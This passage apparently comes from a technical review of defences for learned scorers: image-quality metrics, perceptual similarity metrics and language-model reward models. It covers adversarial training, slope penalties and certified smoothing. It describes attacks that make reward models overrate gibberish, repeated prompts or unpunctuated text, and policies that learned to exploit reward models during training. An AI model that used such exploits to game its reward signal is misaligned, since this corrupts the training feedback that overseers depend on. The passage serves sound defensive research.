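Ribeiro and colleagues show that when a linear model has more weights than training examples, and the radius r is below a threshold that depends on the data, adversarial training still fits every training score exactly. The resulting model has the smallest weights of all the models that fit exactly. Neural networks usually have far more parameters than examples, so by analogy a small radius might do little harm, though the proof covers only linear models.

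At large radii the result is much worse. All the weights become zero once

$$r \;\ge\; \max_j \frac{\big|\sum_i x_{ij}\,y_i\big|}{\sum_i |y_i|},$$

where x_ij is feature j of example i. If features and scores are both measured from their averages, the right-hand side is roughly how far the most useful feature moves when the score moves. When an attacker can change every feature by that much, the safest strategy is to ignore the input and give everything the average score. Such an evaluator is perfectly robust, since no attack can change its score, but it is also useless.

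Neural evaluators could compress their scores towards the mean in the same way, though only the linear theory directly supports this. Comparing the spread of scores on clean images before and after training would reveal uniform compression, which rank correlation can't detect because the order stays the same. The compression matters to anyone who uses a fixed pass mark or has set a tolerated shift τ in points.

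The linear problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, but *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) describes even this optimisation as quite inefficient.

### Attacked images need new labels

The objective compares the evaluator's score for the attacked image x + δ with y, the human score for the original x. If the attack makes the photograph look worse, y is too high for the attacked image, and training on it teaches the evaluator to ignore noise that a quality metric should detect. People can't rate the attacked images because the training loop generates new ones for every batch.

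The usual remedy is to lower the label automatically, using a full-reference metric that compares the attacked image with the original. SSIM is an older formula that returns 1 for identical images and less as their structure diverges. LPIPS compares what a neural network detects in each image and returns 0 for identical images. The new labels are

$$y' = \mathrm{SSIM}(x,\,x+\delta)\cdot y \qquad\text{or}\qquad y' = \big(1-\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)\big)\cdot y.$$

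If SSIM is 0.95, an image with a human score of 80 gets a new label of 76, and one with a score of 20 gets 19. Under this rule, the same perturbation lowers the better image's score by four times as much. That may be roughly right, since noise is easier to see in a clean photograph, but the rule was chosen for convenience and is not based on human ratings.

The 2024 paper that proposed these rules tested them on four no-reference metrics, using about 10,000 rated photographs. It took working evaluators and trained each one further on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The training attack was one PGD step from a random start, at r = 2/255, and the labels followed the SSIM rule. The table compares these evaluators with undefended ones and with ones given plain adversarial training, which uses only attacked images with their old labels.

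The first number in each cell is rank correlation with human scores on clean images. The second, R, measures resistance to a ten-step attack at r = 2/255. R is the average logarithm of the largest possible shift in the score divided by the actual shift, so higher is better. Assuming the logarithm is base 10, an R of 1 means a typical attack moved the score a tenth of the possible distance, and an R of 0 means it moved the score the full distance.

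| Evaluator | Undefended | Plain adversarial training | Clean images added, labels lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearityIQA | 0.931 / 0.18 | 0.824 / 1.49 | 0.922 / 0.73 |
| KonCept512 | 0.925 / 0.35 | 0.868 / 0.87 | 0.913 / 0.63 |
| HyperIQA | 0.894 / −0.17 | 0.778 / 1.38 | 0.891 / 0.62 |
| WSP-IQA | 0.916 / 0.12 | 0.882 / 0.41 | 0.899 / 0.32 |

The adapted method keeps nearly all the clean accuracy and resists the attack much better than no defence. Plain adversarial training resists the attack even better in all four cases, but lowers rank correlation by 0.03 to 0.12. Training with the adapted method took 1.2 to 3.8 times as long as training the undefended evaluators, but the training schedules also differed, so these ratios don't isolate the time added by the attack.

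It isn't clear how much of this is due to the new labels. In a separate comparison on LinearityIQA, training on attacked images alone gave a clean correlation of 0.837. Adding clean images with the labels unchanged raised it to 0.920, and lowering the labels by LPIPS then raised it only to 0.924. Most of the recovered accuracy therefore seems to come from the clean images. The new labels also didn't make scores steadier under the ten-step attack. In the table's one-step training setup, R was 0.84 with unchanged labels, 0.83 with LPIPS and 0.73 with SSIM. This doesn't necessarily count against relabelling, because an attacked image that really does look worse should get a lower score, yet any fall in score lowers R. Human ratings of the attacked images would show whether they do look worse.

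Lowering the labels too far does harm. The researchers also tried the rule y′ = y × (PSNR − 30)/45, where PSNR measures pixel differences in decibels. A change of 2/255 at every value gives a PSNR of about 42, which cuts the label to 27% of its original value. A photograph with a score of 70 is relabelled 19 because of noise that people can barely see. An evaluator trained this way moved further under a one-step attack than the undefended one did (R fell from 0.70 to 0.24). It had learned to give very low scores to faintly noisy images, which stops anyone inflating a score but would let an attacker lower a competitor's.

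Gushchin and colleagues also obtained their best trained metrics with SSIM labels and a radius of 2/255.

### Penalising the slope directly

Engineers can make the score less sensitive to small changes by penalising that sensitivity directly. Under an L∞ limit, the sensitivity is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖₁, which for a linear evaluator is ‖w‖₁. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added a multiple of the square of this sum to the training loss.

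Differentiating a penalty that already contains a gradient requires a second round of backpropagation, which is slow for large networks. Liu and colleagues avoid it by measuring the slope with a small step. They compute the gradient once, keep only its signs d, move the image a distance h in that direction, and see how much the score changes:

$$\text{loss} = L\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\left(\frac{f(x+h\,d)-f(x)}{h}\right)^2.$$

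This is close to training against a one-step attack of radius h. The penalty compares the evaluator's scores for the original and altered images, so the altered image needs no human label, but this assumes that the correct score is the same for both.

They trained four metrics on 80% of a collection of rated photographs and attacked the remaining 20%. Clean rank correlation fell by 0.04 for HyperIQA and by about 0.01 or less for the other three. The benefit under an FGSM attack varied enormously:

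| Evaluator | Clean correlation, before → after | Correlation with human scores under FGSM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899 → 0.859 | 0.021 → 0.810 |
| MANIQA | 0.876 → 0.871 | 0.417 → 0.772 |
| DBCNN | 0.866 → 0.856 | −0.318 → 0.200 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.832 → 0.820 | −0.375 → −0.347 |

HyperIQA recovered almost completely, while LinearityIQA still ranked the attacked images in roughly reverse order. FGSM moves an image along the signs of the gradient, which is the direction the penalty flattens, so this test favours the penalty. The improvement was generally smaller against two black-box attacks, partly because those attacks did less damage to begin with.

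The results depended heavily on the step size h. For DBCNN, a step of 0.001 gave a correlation of 0.577 under attack but cut the correlation on clean images to 0.788. With steps of 0.1 and 1, the clean correlation stayed near 0.85, but the correlation under attack was about −0.4. A large step gives the average slope over a long distance, and the score can be much steeper close to the image.

The 2024 relabelling experiment also tested this penalty against the ten-step attack. LinearityIQA and WSP-IQA kept their clean accuracy almost unchanged but gained little or no resistance, as R went from 0.18 to 0.30 and from 0.12 to 0.11. For KonCept512 and HyperIQA, R rose to 1.10 and 0.74, but clean correlation fell by 0.10 and 0.05. The penalty seems to have helped only where it also reduced accuracy. It also wasn't consistently faster than relabelling. Training LinearityIQA took 79 minutes with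 the penalty and 275 with relabelling, but HyperIQA took 219 with the penalty and 163 with relabelling.

### Perceptual similarity metrics

An attacker could alter either input to a perceptual similarity metric, so its trainers must choose which to attack. R-LPIPS, an adversarially trained version of LPIPS, was trained on triplets of a reference and two distorted copies, with one of the three images attacked. The relabelling experiment attacked both distorted copies at once.

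They then tested how often each metric matched people's judgement of which copy was closer to the reference. Undefended LPIPS matched it 74% of the time on clean images. Under a PGD attack at r = 2/255, LPIPS matched it 17% of the time, R-LPIPS 28%, and the best of the newer versions 33%. Random guessing would match people's choices about half the time, so attackers could still reverse most of the trained metrics' choices. At r = 10/255, the best version fell to 14%.

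The same kind of training looks far more successful on a second task. The researchers ranked 10,125 distorted images by their LPIPS distance from the originals and compared the ranking with human scores. At r = 10/255, undefended LPIPS had a rank correlation of 0.17, R-LPIPS 0.61, and the best new version 0.77. Many of those images differ greatly in quality, so a moderate shift in a score changes few positions in the ranking. There is much less room for error when choosing between two copies that may be nearly equal in quality.

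*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) instead builds the metric on a robust version of CLIP, a general model of images and text. If one robust base model could serve many metrics, developers would need to do the compute-intensive training only once.

### Where the training stops helping

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks that haven't been tried. The k-step attack finds one bad change to each image, but a worse one may exist. Training therefore reduces only a lower bound on the true worst-case error, and a small training loss may only mean that the attack was weak. A linear evaluator is the exception, because its score can't move by more than r‖w‖₁ on any input. A neural network's gradient varies from image to image, so robustness on the training images doesn't guarantee robustness on new ones. Ribeiro and colleagues note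 that errors under attack are often much larger on test inputs than during training.

It is well known that training against a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In the relabelling experiment, one version of LinearityIQA was trained against a single PGD step at r = 8/255, with labels lowered using a multi-scale form of SSIM. Against a one-step attack, its R was 1.23, which suggests that a typical attack moved the score by about 6% of the possible distance. Against a ten-step attack at the same radius, R fell to 0.05, which suggests nearly 90%. Neither the one-step test nor the model's clean correlation of 0.926 revealed this weakness.

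Gushchin and colleagues found that training at a larger radius r made the evaluator less robust but more accurate on clean inputs, the opposite of what one would expect. They used a two-step attack, and one or two steps may be too few to find the worst change in a larger region. The evaluator could then learn to resist that attack while staying close to its original state, which was accurate but fragile.

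Training against one type of attack can also make an evaluator more vulnerable to another. The relabelling researchers tested LinearityIQA against 16 attacks, most of which were not used in training. R improved for nearly all of them, for example from −0.26 to 0.25 for a many-step version of FGSM. For the recolouring attack AdvCF, R fell from 1.9 to 1.1, which means the attack moved the score several times further than before, although AdvCF was still one of the weaker attacks on the defended metric. Text scorers have a similar problem with different kinds of edits.

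Adversarial training avoids the main problem in testing purifiers because it adds no separate component for the attacker to learn about. An ordinary white-box attack on the trained evaluator is already adaptive. The relabelling researchers compared it with resizing and cropping on KonCept512, choosing settings that left clean correlation at about 0.91 for each. Under a ten-step attack that ignored the defence, resizing had an R of 0.83 and adversarial training 0.59. When the attack took the resizing into account, its R fell to 0.25, below the 0.35 of the undefended evaluator, while adversarial training stayed at 0.59. Adding a light crop to the adversarially trained evaluator raised its R under the adaptive attack to 0.77, with no loss of clean accuracy.

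## Does adversarial training work for reward models and other text scorers?

The recipe for images needs a perturbation radius r and a human score for each input, and text scorers usually have neither. Counting edits is a poor substitute for r, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting every word can preserve it. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on 28 transformations that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing, but *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that some of them may not preserve it perfectly.

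A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and engineers can perturb those numbers as they would pixels. The perturbed embeddings usually match no text that anyone could submit, but engineers hope that training on them also helps the model resist attacks that use real text.

The labels are different too. A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which human judges chose one, a, and rejected the other, b. Training treats the probability of that choice as

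$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(a)-f(b))}}$$

and adjusts the model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. A gap of two points gives a probability of 0.88, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. No single response has a correct score, so an attack succeeds only by reversing a pair. Each pair therefore has a margin, because the attack has to close the whole gap before it counts.

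### A penalty that only counts increases

Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever, a reranker and a reward model with about 110 million, 600 million and 3 billion parameters. Three of their training methods alter each text once and add a penalty if the altered version x′ scores higher than the original x:

$$\text{loss} = L + w\,\max\big(0,\; f(x')-f(x)\big)^2,$$

where L is the usual ranking loss on unaltered text and w sets the weight of the penalty. If the original scores 1.2 and the altered version 1.5, the penalty is 0.09w. If the altered version scores 0.9, there is no penalty. Engineers call this shape a hinge because it is flat on one side and rises on the other.

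One method inserts, deletes or swaps a few characters or words in the text. Another uses the model's gradient to pick a replacement token that should raise the score. The third inserts an unrelated sentence. For retrievers and rerankers, Tamber and colleagues also insert the search query into irrelevant passages and apply the penalty if the altered passage scores higher than the relevant one.

The hinge avoids most of the relabelling problem that image metrics have, because it only requires that the altered text be no better than the original, and nobody has to judge how much worse it is. Scrambling characters or adding irrelevant sentences almost never improves a text, though a word swap could occasionally do so. The hinge doesn't stop the score from falling, so it offers no protection against someone who can tamper with a competitor's text.

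The embedding method takes one gradient step that makes the ranking worse, then trains on the clean and perturbed versions together. The paraphrase method asks another language model to reword each text and penalises the squared difference between the two scores. A combined method uses all the methods except paraphrasing and, to save compute, applies one randomly chosen text alteration to each text. Training the reward model this way took about 36 GPU-hours. Testing a finished reward model with the gradient-guided attack took another 24.

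### What the attacks could still do

To test the reward models, Tamber and colleagues took 100 prompts, each with one chosen and three rejected responses that every model ranked correctly before the attack. They edited each rejected response until it outscored the chosen one or the search reached 512 steps, scoring 256 candidate edits per step. Two of the attacks used the same string edits and gradient-guided swaps as the training. A third used a separate language model to suggest plausible replacement words, which none of the training methods did, so it tests whether robustness carries over to a new kind of attack.

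The table gives the success rate of each attack on the reward model at medium training strength, with the average number of steps in brackets. The last column is the average accuracy on two benchmarks of preferences between responses.

| Training | String edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3% |
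| String edits | 67% (256) | 88% (176) | 96% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89% (148) | 93% (123) | 98% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 93% (128) | 94% (118) | 99% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

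Combined training stopped about a third of the attacks it had trained against, but almost none of the fluent swaps. It also made attacks take more steps, though the bracketed averages exaggerate the increase somewhat because they count every failed attack as 512 steps. A successful gradient-guided attack took about 73 steps on the undefended model and 141 on the combined one.

These attacks allow so many edits that the text may no longer deserve its old score. In one example, 113 fluent swaps turned half of an irrelevant passage about trees into nonsense about coffee cravings. The edited passage, which was no longer entirely off topic, then ranked first for a question about caffeine.

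The other two models gained less. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded against every version of the retriever, although combined training raised the average number of steps from 16 to 24. Against the reranker, the swaps' success rate fell only from 98% to 95%, while the average number of steps rose from 62 to 151.

Training was most effective against inserted sentences. It cut the attack's success rate from 21% to 0.3% for the reranker and from 31% to 10% for the retriever. But the test inserted random sentences, so an attacker who searched for the sentences that raised the score most would probably succeed more often.

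Stronger adversarial training can also help a lot. At the highest strength, training on gradient-guided swaps alone cut the success rate of string edits to 30% and of gradient-guided swaps to 42%, both well below the rates for the combined model in the table. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.8%, but fluent swaps still succeeded 90% of the time.

The size of the search matters at least as much as the choice of attack. Tamber and colleagues tested string edits on the retriever with a small search of 64 candidates per step for 128 steps. The attack succeeded 72% of the time without adversarial training and 9% of the time with strong training on string edits. The full search, which scores 16 times as many candidates in total, raised those rates to 99.7% and 78%. It stops at 512 steps, so its success rates are also lower bounds.

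Training on large amounts of ordinary data may sometimes give similar protection. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three public Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as the researchers knew, had no adversarial training. String edits succeeded against the 3-billion-parameter version 57% of the time and gradient-guided swaps 68%, about the same as for their combined model. The 3-billion-parameter version also withstood fluent swaps for longer. But string edits succeeded 84% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version, so neither size nor data reliably makes a reward model robust.

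### Partial transfer

To measure transfer, Tamber and colleagues trained each model at several strengths and computed the rank correlation between training strength and resistance to each attack. For the reward model, the strength of training on string edits had a correlation of 0.86 with resistance to gradient-guided swaps and 0.67 with resistance to fluent swaps. When the model was trained on gradient-guided swaps, the correlations were 0.91 for resistance to string edits and 0.72 for resistance to fluent swaps. The embedding method's correlations were only 0.17 to 0.40 across the three attacks.

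These correlations measure how consistently training helps, which can differ from how much it helps. For the retriever, training on string edits had a correlation of 0.87 with resistance to gradient-guided swaps, but even the strongest training stopped none of those attacks.

Training transferred less well between string edits and inserted content. Training the reranker on string edits made it slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences, whose success rate rose from 21% to between 23% and 29%, depending on strength. Training on inserted sentences raised the success rate of string edits against the reranker from 94% to 96%, but lowered it against the reward model from 93% to 85%. Results for one kind of text scorer therefore may not apply to another.

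### Why accuracy holds up better than for images

Text scorers lost much less clean accuracy than the image metrics did under plain adversarial training. Combined training raised the retriever's average ranking quality from 57.0 to 57.7 on a 100-point scale, and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4. The 3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, but an 8-billion-parameter version's rose from 66.9% to 67.8%. The embedding method, which did little for robustness, gave the retriever its highest ranking quality, 58.1.

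Part of this contrast comes from the training recipe. Tamber and colleagues always kept the ordinary loss on clean text, and adding clean images recovered most of the accuracy that image metrics had lost. They chose the medium strength because it gave the lowest clean loss on held-out data, and aimed for low and high strengths that still beat the undefended model. The lower clean loss they report therefore partly reflects how they picked the settings. The benchmark scores are better evidence, and they show small gains for search models and roughly no change for reward models.

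The tasks also differ. Faint noise is relevant to an image-quality score, but a typing error or a stray sentence gives little reason to raise a reward model's score, and the hinge still allows the score to fall.

### Language models trained on hardened reward models

Tamber and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to earn high scores from either an undefended reward model or one hardened by combined training at medium or high strength. A standard KL-divergence penalty discouraged the language model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Language models trained with the hardened reward models tended to drift less.

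They also produced slightly better responses according to Gemini 3 Flash, which compared answers to 1,774 prompts. With the weaker drift penalty, the model trained on the medium-strength reward model won 46.3% of comparisons against the one trained on the undefended reward model and lost 42.6%, for an average advantage of 0.07 on a scale from −2 to 2. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%, for an average advantage of 0.10. These differences are statistically significant but small compared with the effect of reinforcement learning, which gave the model trained on the undefended reward model an advantage of 0.21 to 0.29 over the original Llama model.

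The high-strength reward model gave equally good results even though its clean loss was slightly higher than the undefended model's and its benchmark accuracy was almost the same. This suggests that robustness itself helped, since extra accuracy can hardly explain the gain. However, the judge is also a learned evaluator and may make some of the same mistakes as the reward models.

### Searching for whole responses

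A language model in training can write any response, so it doesn't have to start from an existing one and edit it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate language model, the adversarial policy, to find poor responses with high scores. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: the target f₁ and a second model f₂. The policy earns

$$f_1(y) - \lambda f_2(y) \quad\text{if } f_1(y) > T,$$

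and a much lower reward otherwise. T is the average score that f₁ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt, and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 from f₁ and −2 from f₂ earns 21, while a good response that scores 2 from both earns −18. The policy therefore learns to write responses that f₁ scores above average and f₂ scores very low.

To check that these responses were bad, Bukharin and colleagues asked four people to compare 50 pairs for each attack. An attack succeeds when the target reward model gives the higher score to the response people consider worse. The table compares Adv-RM with swapping in synonyms and with ordinary reinforcement learning run for three times the best number of steps.

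| Reward model attacked | Synonym swaps | Prolonged ordinary training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The reward models had different weaknesses. Skywork gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest model to text without punctuation. Attacks rarely worked on a reward model other than the one they targeted. Language models were less reliable judges than people. For Llama-Nemotron, the success rate was 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B. The researchers suspect that such responses can also fool these judges.

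Bukharin and colleagues train the reward model on pairs in which an adversarial response is rejected in favour of an ordinary response with an above-average score. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrain the model from scratch, and repeat the attack on the new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. This shows that the model resists that particular search, which misses any bad response that both reward models overrate. Adding many more pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar.

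Language models trained with the adversarially trained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Their peak performance was only slightly higher in a synthetic test, where a large reward model replaced human judgement, so the main benefit is that training goes wrong later. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

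The gain requires three times as much compute. Ordinary training of one reward model and one language model took 224 GPU-hours, while Adv-RM took 672 in total. Each round requires training a new adversarial policy and a new reward model, which together use as much compute as a complete ordinary run.

The main alternative is an ensemble, which trains several reward models and uses their average score, sometimes minus a penalty for disagreement. Adv-RM did as well as or better than both versions in the synthetic test, and gave more stable training on real data. The correlation between two reward models' disagreement and response quality, measured separately, helps explain this. It was close to zero (−0.05) among ordinary responses, so penalising disagreement mostly adds noise there. Among adversarial responses it was −0.70, which makes disagreement useful for finding very bad responses.

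### Unrelated responses and paraphrases

Some training methods need no search. *RRM* (2024) adds training pairs that mix responses from different prompts, so that the reward model learns to separate an answer's quality from superficial features. For example, if judges often choose longer responses, a reward model may learn to reward length regardless of the question. Adding long answers to other questions as losers makes length a weaker predictor of the winner. *RRM* reports that this improves test accuracy and leads to better language models.

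Bukharin and colleagues also found that this method worked well in their tests, although training with Adv-RM was more stable. They suggest using both. When they used unrelated responses as an attack in the synthetic test, none succeeded, because the reward model already gave those responses low scores. The benefit of training on them therefore probably comes from weakening the model's reliance on features such as length.

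Paraphrase training has produced conflicting results. *reWordBench* reports that training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores also helps with other transformations, including ones very unlike paraphrases. Tamber and colleagues found paraphrase training the weakest of their methods. After it, gradient-guided swaps still succeeded against the reward model 94% of the time, and the reranker was slightly easier to attack than before.

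*reWordBench* measures how far accuracy drops under a fixed set of transformations, while Tamber and colleagues search thousands of edits for those that raise the score most. Paraphrase training may well make typical edits less harmful without removing the worst ones. That would be enough for users who reword text without trying to raise the score, but a language model optimising against the score behaves more like the search.

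### Editing the reward head without retraining

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, skip retraining altogether. In most reward models, the last step multiplies a list of internal features h by a list of weights w, called the reward head, to give the score w·h. *HARVE* changes only w:

1. Take pairs of good responses and copies with a planted fault, such as a missing caveat or an invented authority. Keep the pairs in which the faulty copy scores higher.
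2. For each type of fault, average the change in h from the good response to the faulty one. This gives a direction in feature space.
3. Subtract from w its component along these directions, multiplied by a strength α.

If w is (3, 4) and the fault direction is the first feature, α = 1 gives (0, 4), so the score ignores that feature. With α = 1.25, w becomes (−0.75, 4), so the feature lowers the score. The researchers chose α separately for each of eight reward models, always between 1.10 and 2.50. Their edits therefore penalise features associated with the faults, which could also penalise honest responses that share those features.

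Editing raised the share of pairs ranked correctly on the three or four types of fault that each edit targeted. The paper reports an average gain of 21.1 percentage points over the original reward models and 13.7 over the better of two fine-tuned versions, but its results for the individual models average closer to 24 and 17. On the other types of fault, five models improved and three got slightly worse, although the paper's text reports that all eight improved. Fine-tuning did better than editing on those other faults for five of the eight models.

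The fine-tuning in this comparison was light. It mixed about 157 pairs of the new kind with three or five times as many general ones, and several models barely changed. In one model, accuracy on the targeted faults rose from 75.1% to 76.9% with fine-tuning and to 92.4% with *HARVE*. This shows that editing uses a small number of examples very efficiently, but a comparison with Adv-RM or the combined training of Tamber and colleagues would be much more informative.

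The result suggests that some of the weakness is in how the reward head weighs features the model already has. If so, full retraining takes more compute than necessary to fix a known fault. Adversarial training is still useful for finding faults that nobody has listed. A search could supply examples of these faults and an edit to the reward head could then correct them, but *HARVE* doesn't include a search or test its edited models in reinforcement learning.

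In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also use the reward model's internal features, but to detect exploits. One model searches for responses that exploit a fixed reward model, while another learns to recognise them from those features. They report that a detector trained in one domain helps suppress exploits in others, which is more encouraging than the uneven transfer Tamber and colleagues found between types of edit.

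### Retraining on exploits from an earlier run

The most direct test of repairing a reward model's known faults comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. During training, a second language model identified 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to overvalue, such as asking several questions at once. The researchers then built about 15,000 pairs in which a reply with at least one of these behaviours was ranked below a reply with none, added them to the roughly 30,000 original pairs, and retrained the reward model.

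The reward model's accuracy hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new language model trained on it mostly found new exploits, and its quality on a separate counselling benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

This result is compatible with Adv-RM's, although the two seem to conflict. Adv-RM also mainly postponed the decline, and it attacked the reward model again after the first retraining, whereas Baldo and colleagues retrained once on exploits from an earlier run. Their choice of winning replies may also have limited the benefit. Each winner had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new pairs could have reinforced any mistakes that weren't on the list.

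Some exploits are also hard to express as a pair. When the language model trained on the original reward model alone, the share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The fault is the repetition across thousands of replies, since a single reply that begins this way is fine. Marking one as the loser teaches the reward model that the word itself is bad.

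## What can be proved about a continuous score?

Purification and adversarial training both leave room for a stronger attack that nobody has tried yet. A certificate removes that doubt for one precisely described set of attacks. For a scorer g and an input x, the usual goal is to prove that

$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\le\tau\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_2\le r.$$

The guarantee also covers adaptive attacks, because the proof doesn't depend on how the attacker finds δ. Shumitskaya and colleagues seek this guarantee for image-quality metrics, and also want the scores to still agree with human ratings almost as well as before.

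As with purification, the defender never sees the original image, but a certificate for the received image can still cover the original because distance is symmetric. Suppose an image x′ arrives and the scorer certifies that no change of size up to r can move its score by more than τ. If the attacker changed the original by at most r, the original is also within r of x′, so its score is within τ of the score of x′. An attacker may be able to widen these bounds, but they will still be correct.

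### Limiting the slope

The oldest approach limits how steep the scorer can be. A function is L-Lipschitz if

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for all pairs of inputs, so a change of size r moves the score by at most Lr. For a linear evaluator, L is the L2 norm of its weights. The weights (3, −1, 0.5) from the earlier example have a norm of about 3.2, so a change with an L2 norm of 0.1 can move the score by at most 0.32.

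The simplest bound for a neural network multiplies the largest stretch factors of its layers. If each of 50 layers can stretch some direction by a factor of 1.2, the product is about 9,100. This is usually far too pessimistic, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. The bound is valid, but at L = 9,100 it guarantees only that an attack of size 0.1 moves the score by at most 910 points, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 100.

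Engineers can instead build the limit into the network by preventing every layer from stretching any direction by a factor of more than 1. LipSim, a perceptual similarity metric, works this way. Shumitskaya and colleagues object that the restriction reduces accuracy and would be harder to impose on no-reference metrics, whose architectures are more complicated. Zhang and Frank add in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) that Lipschitz analysis typically needs access to the model's parameters and scales poorly to deep networks.

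### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's interior. Its simplest version adds Gaussian noise G, with standard deviation σ at every pixel, and reports the mean score of the noisy copies:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+G)],\qquad G\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The mean has a limited slope even if f jumps abruptly, because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. To find the limit, take any direction u of length 1. Moving the derivative from f onto the Gaussian density gives the slope of g in that direction as

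$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot G)\,f(x+G)\big].$$

Suppose f lies between 0 and M. Since u·G averages zero, subtracting M/2 from f leaves this expression unchanged, and f − M/2 never exceeds M/2 in size. The slope is therefore at most

$$\frac{M}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}|u\cdot G|=\frac{M}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{M}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

With M = 100 and σ = 0.25, the slope is at most about 160 points per unit of L2 distance, so an attack of size 0.1 can move the score by at most about 16 points. More noise would tighten the bound, but σ = 0.25 is already a quarter of the brightness range, and the evaluator has to score images with that much noise added.

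A sharper version, which Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, take from earlier work on classifiers, also uses the mean score itself:

$$M\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{g(x)}{M}\right)-\tfrac{r}{\sigma}\right)\le g(x+\delta)\le M\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{g(x)}{M}\right)+\tfrac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With the same settings, a score of 60 could move anywhere between 44.2 and 74.3. A score of 90 has a narrower interval, from 81.1 to 95.4, because it is closer to the end of the scale.

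These intervals are wide because the certificate uses only the mean and the range. A mean of 60 might come from noisy copies that all score close to 60, or from an evaluator that jumps from 0 to 100 at a boundary, with 60% of the copies on the high side. The bound has to hold in the second case too, where a small shift of the input towards the high side moves many copies across the boundary at once.

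### Why the median gives tighter bounds

Chiang and colleagues replaced the mean with the median. Their certificate says that for every change up to r, the median stays between two percentiles of the noisy scores for the image that arrived:

$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;\operatorname{med}f(x+\delta+G)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x),$$

where q_p(x) is the score below which a fraction p of the noisy copies fall. At r/σ = 0.4, these are the 34.5th and 65.5th percentiles.

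The proof of the upper bound turns the score into a yes-or-no question:

1. Let t be the 65.5th percentile of the noisy scores, and ask of each noisy copy whether it scores t or less. For the image as received, at least 65.5% of the copies do.
2. An attack moves the centre of the noise by at most r. Among all sets of images that hold 65.5% of the noise, the one that loses most when the centre moves is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.
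3. For that half-space, the boundary lies 0.4σ from the centre, because Φ(0.4) = 0.655. A move of 0.4σ straight towards it puts the centre exactly on the boundary, with half the noise on each side.
4. At least half the noisy copies of the attacked image therefore score t or less, so their median is at most t.

The lower bound follows in the same way. Step 2 applies the bound on the mean to a function that returns only 0 or 1, and the bound is tight there because the range is narrow. The median certificate doesn't require a known range for f, so it suits reward models and other scorers with no fixed scale.

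For example, suppose an evaluator gives twenty noisy copies of an image these scores, in order:

52, 52, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58, 59, 59, 60, 60, 61, 61, 61, 63, 63, 64, 65, 67, 73.

The mean and median are both 60. For now, we treat the twenty scores as the whole distribution. The 34.5th percentile is the seventh score, 58, and the 65.5th is the fourteenth, 61. The certified interval at r = 0.1 and σ = 0.25 is therefore 58 to 61, about a tenth as wide as the interval from the mean and range. The interval would be the same if the highest score had been 7,300.

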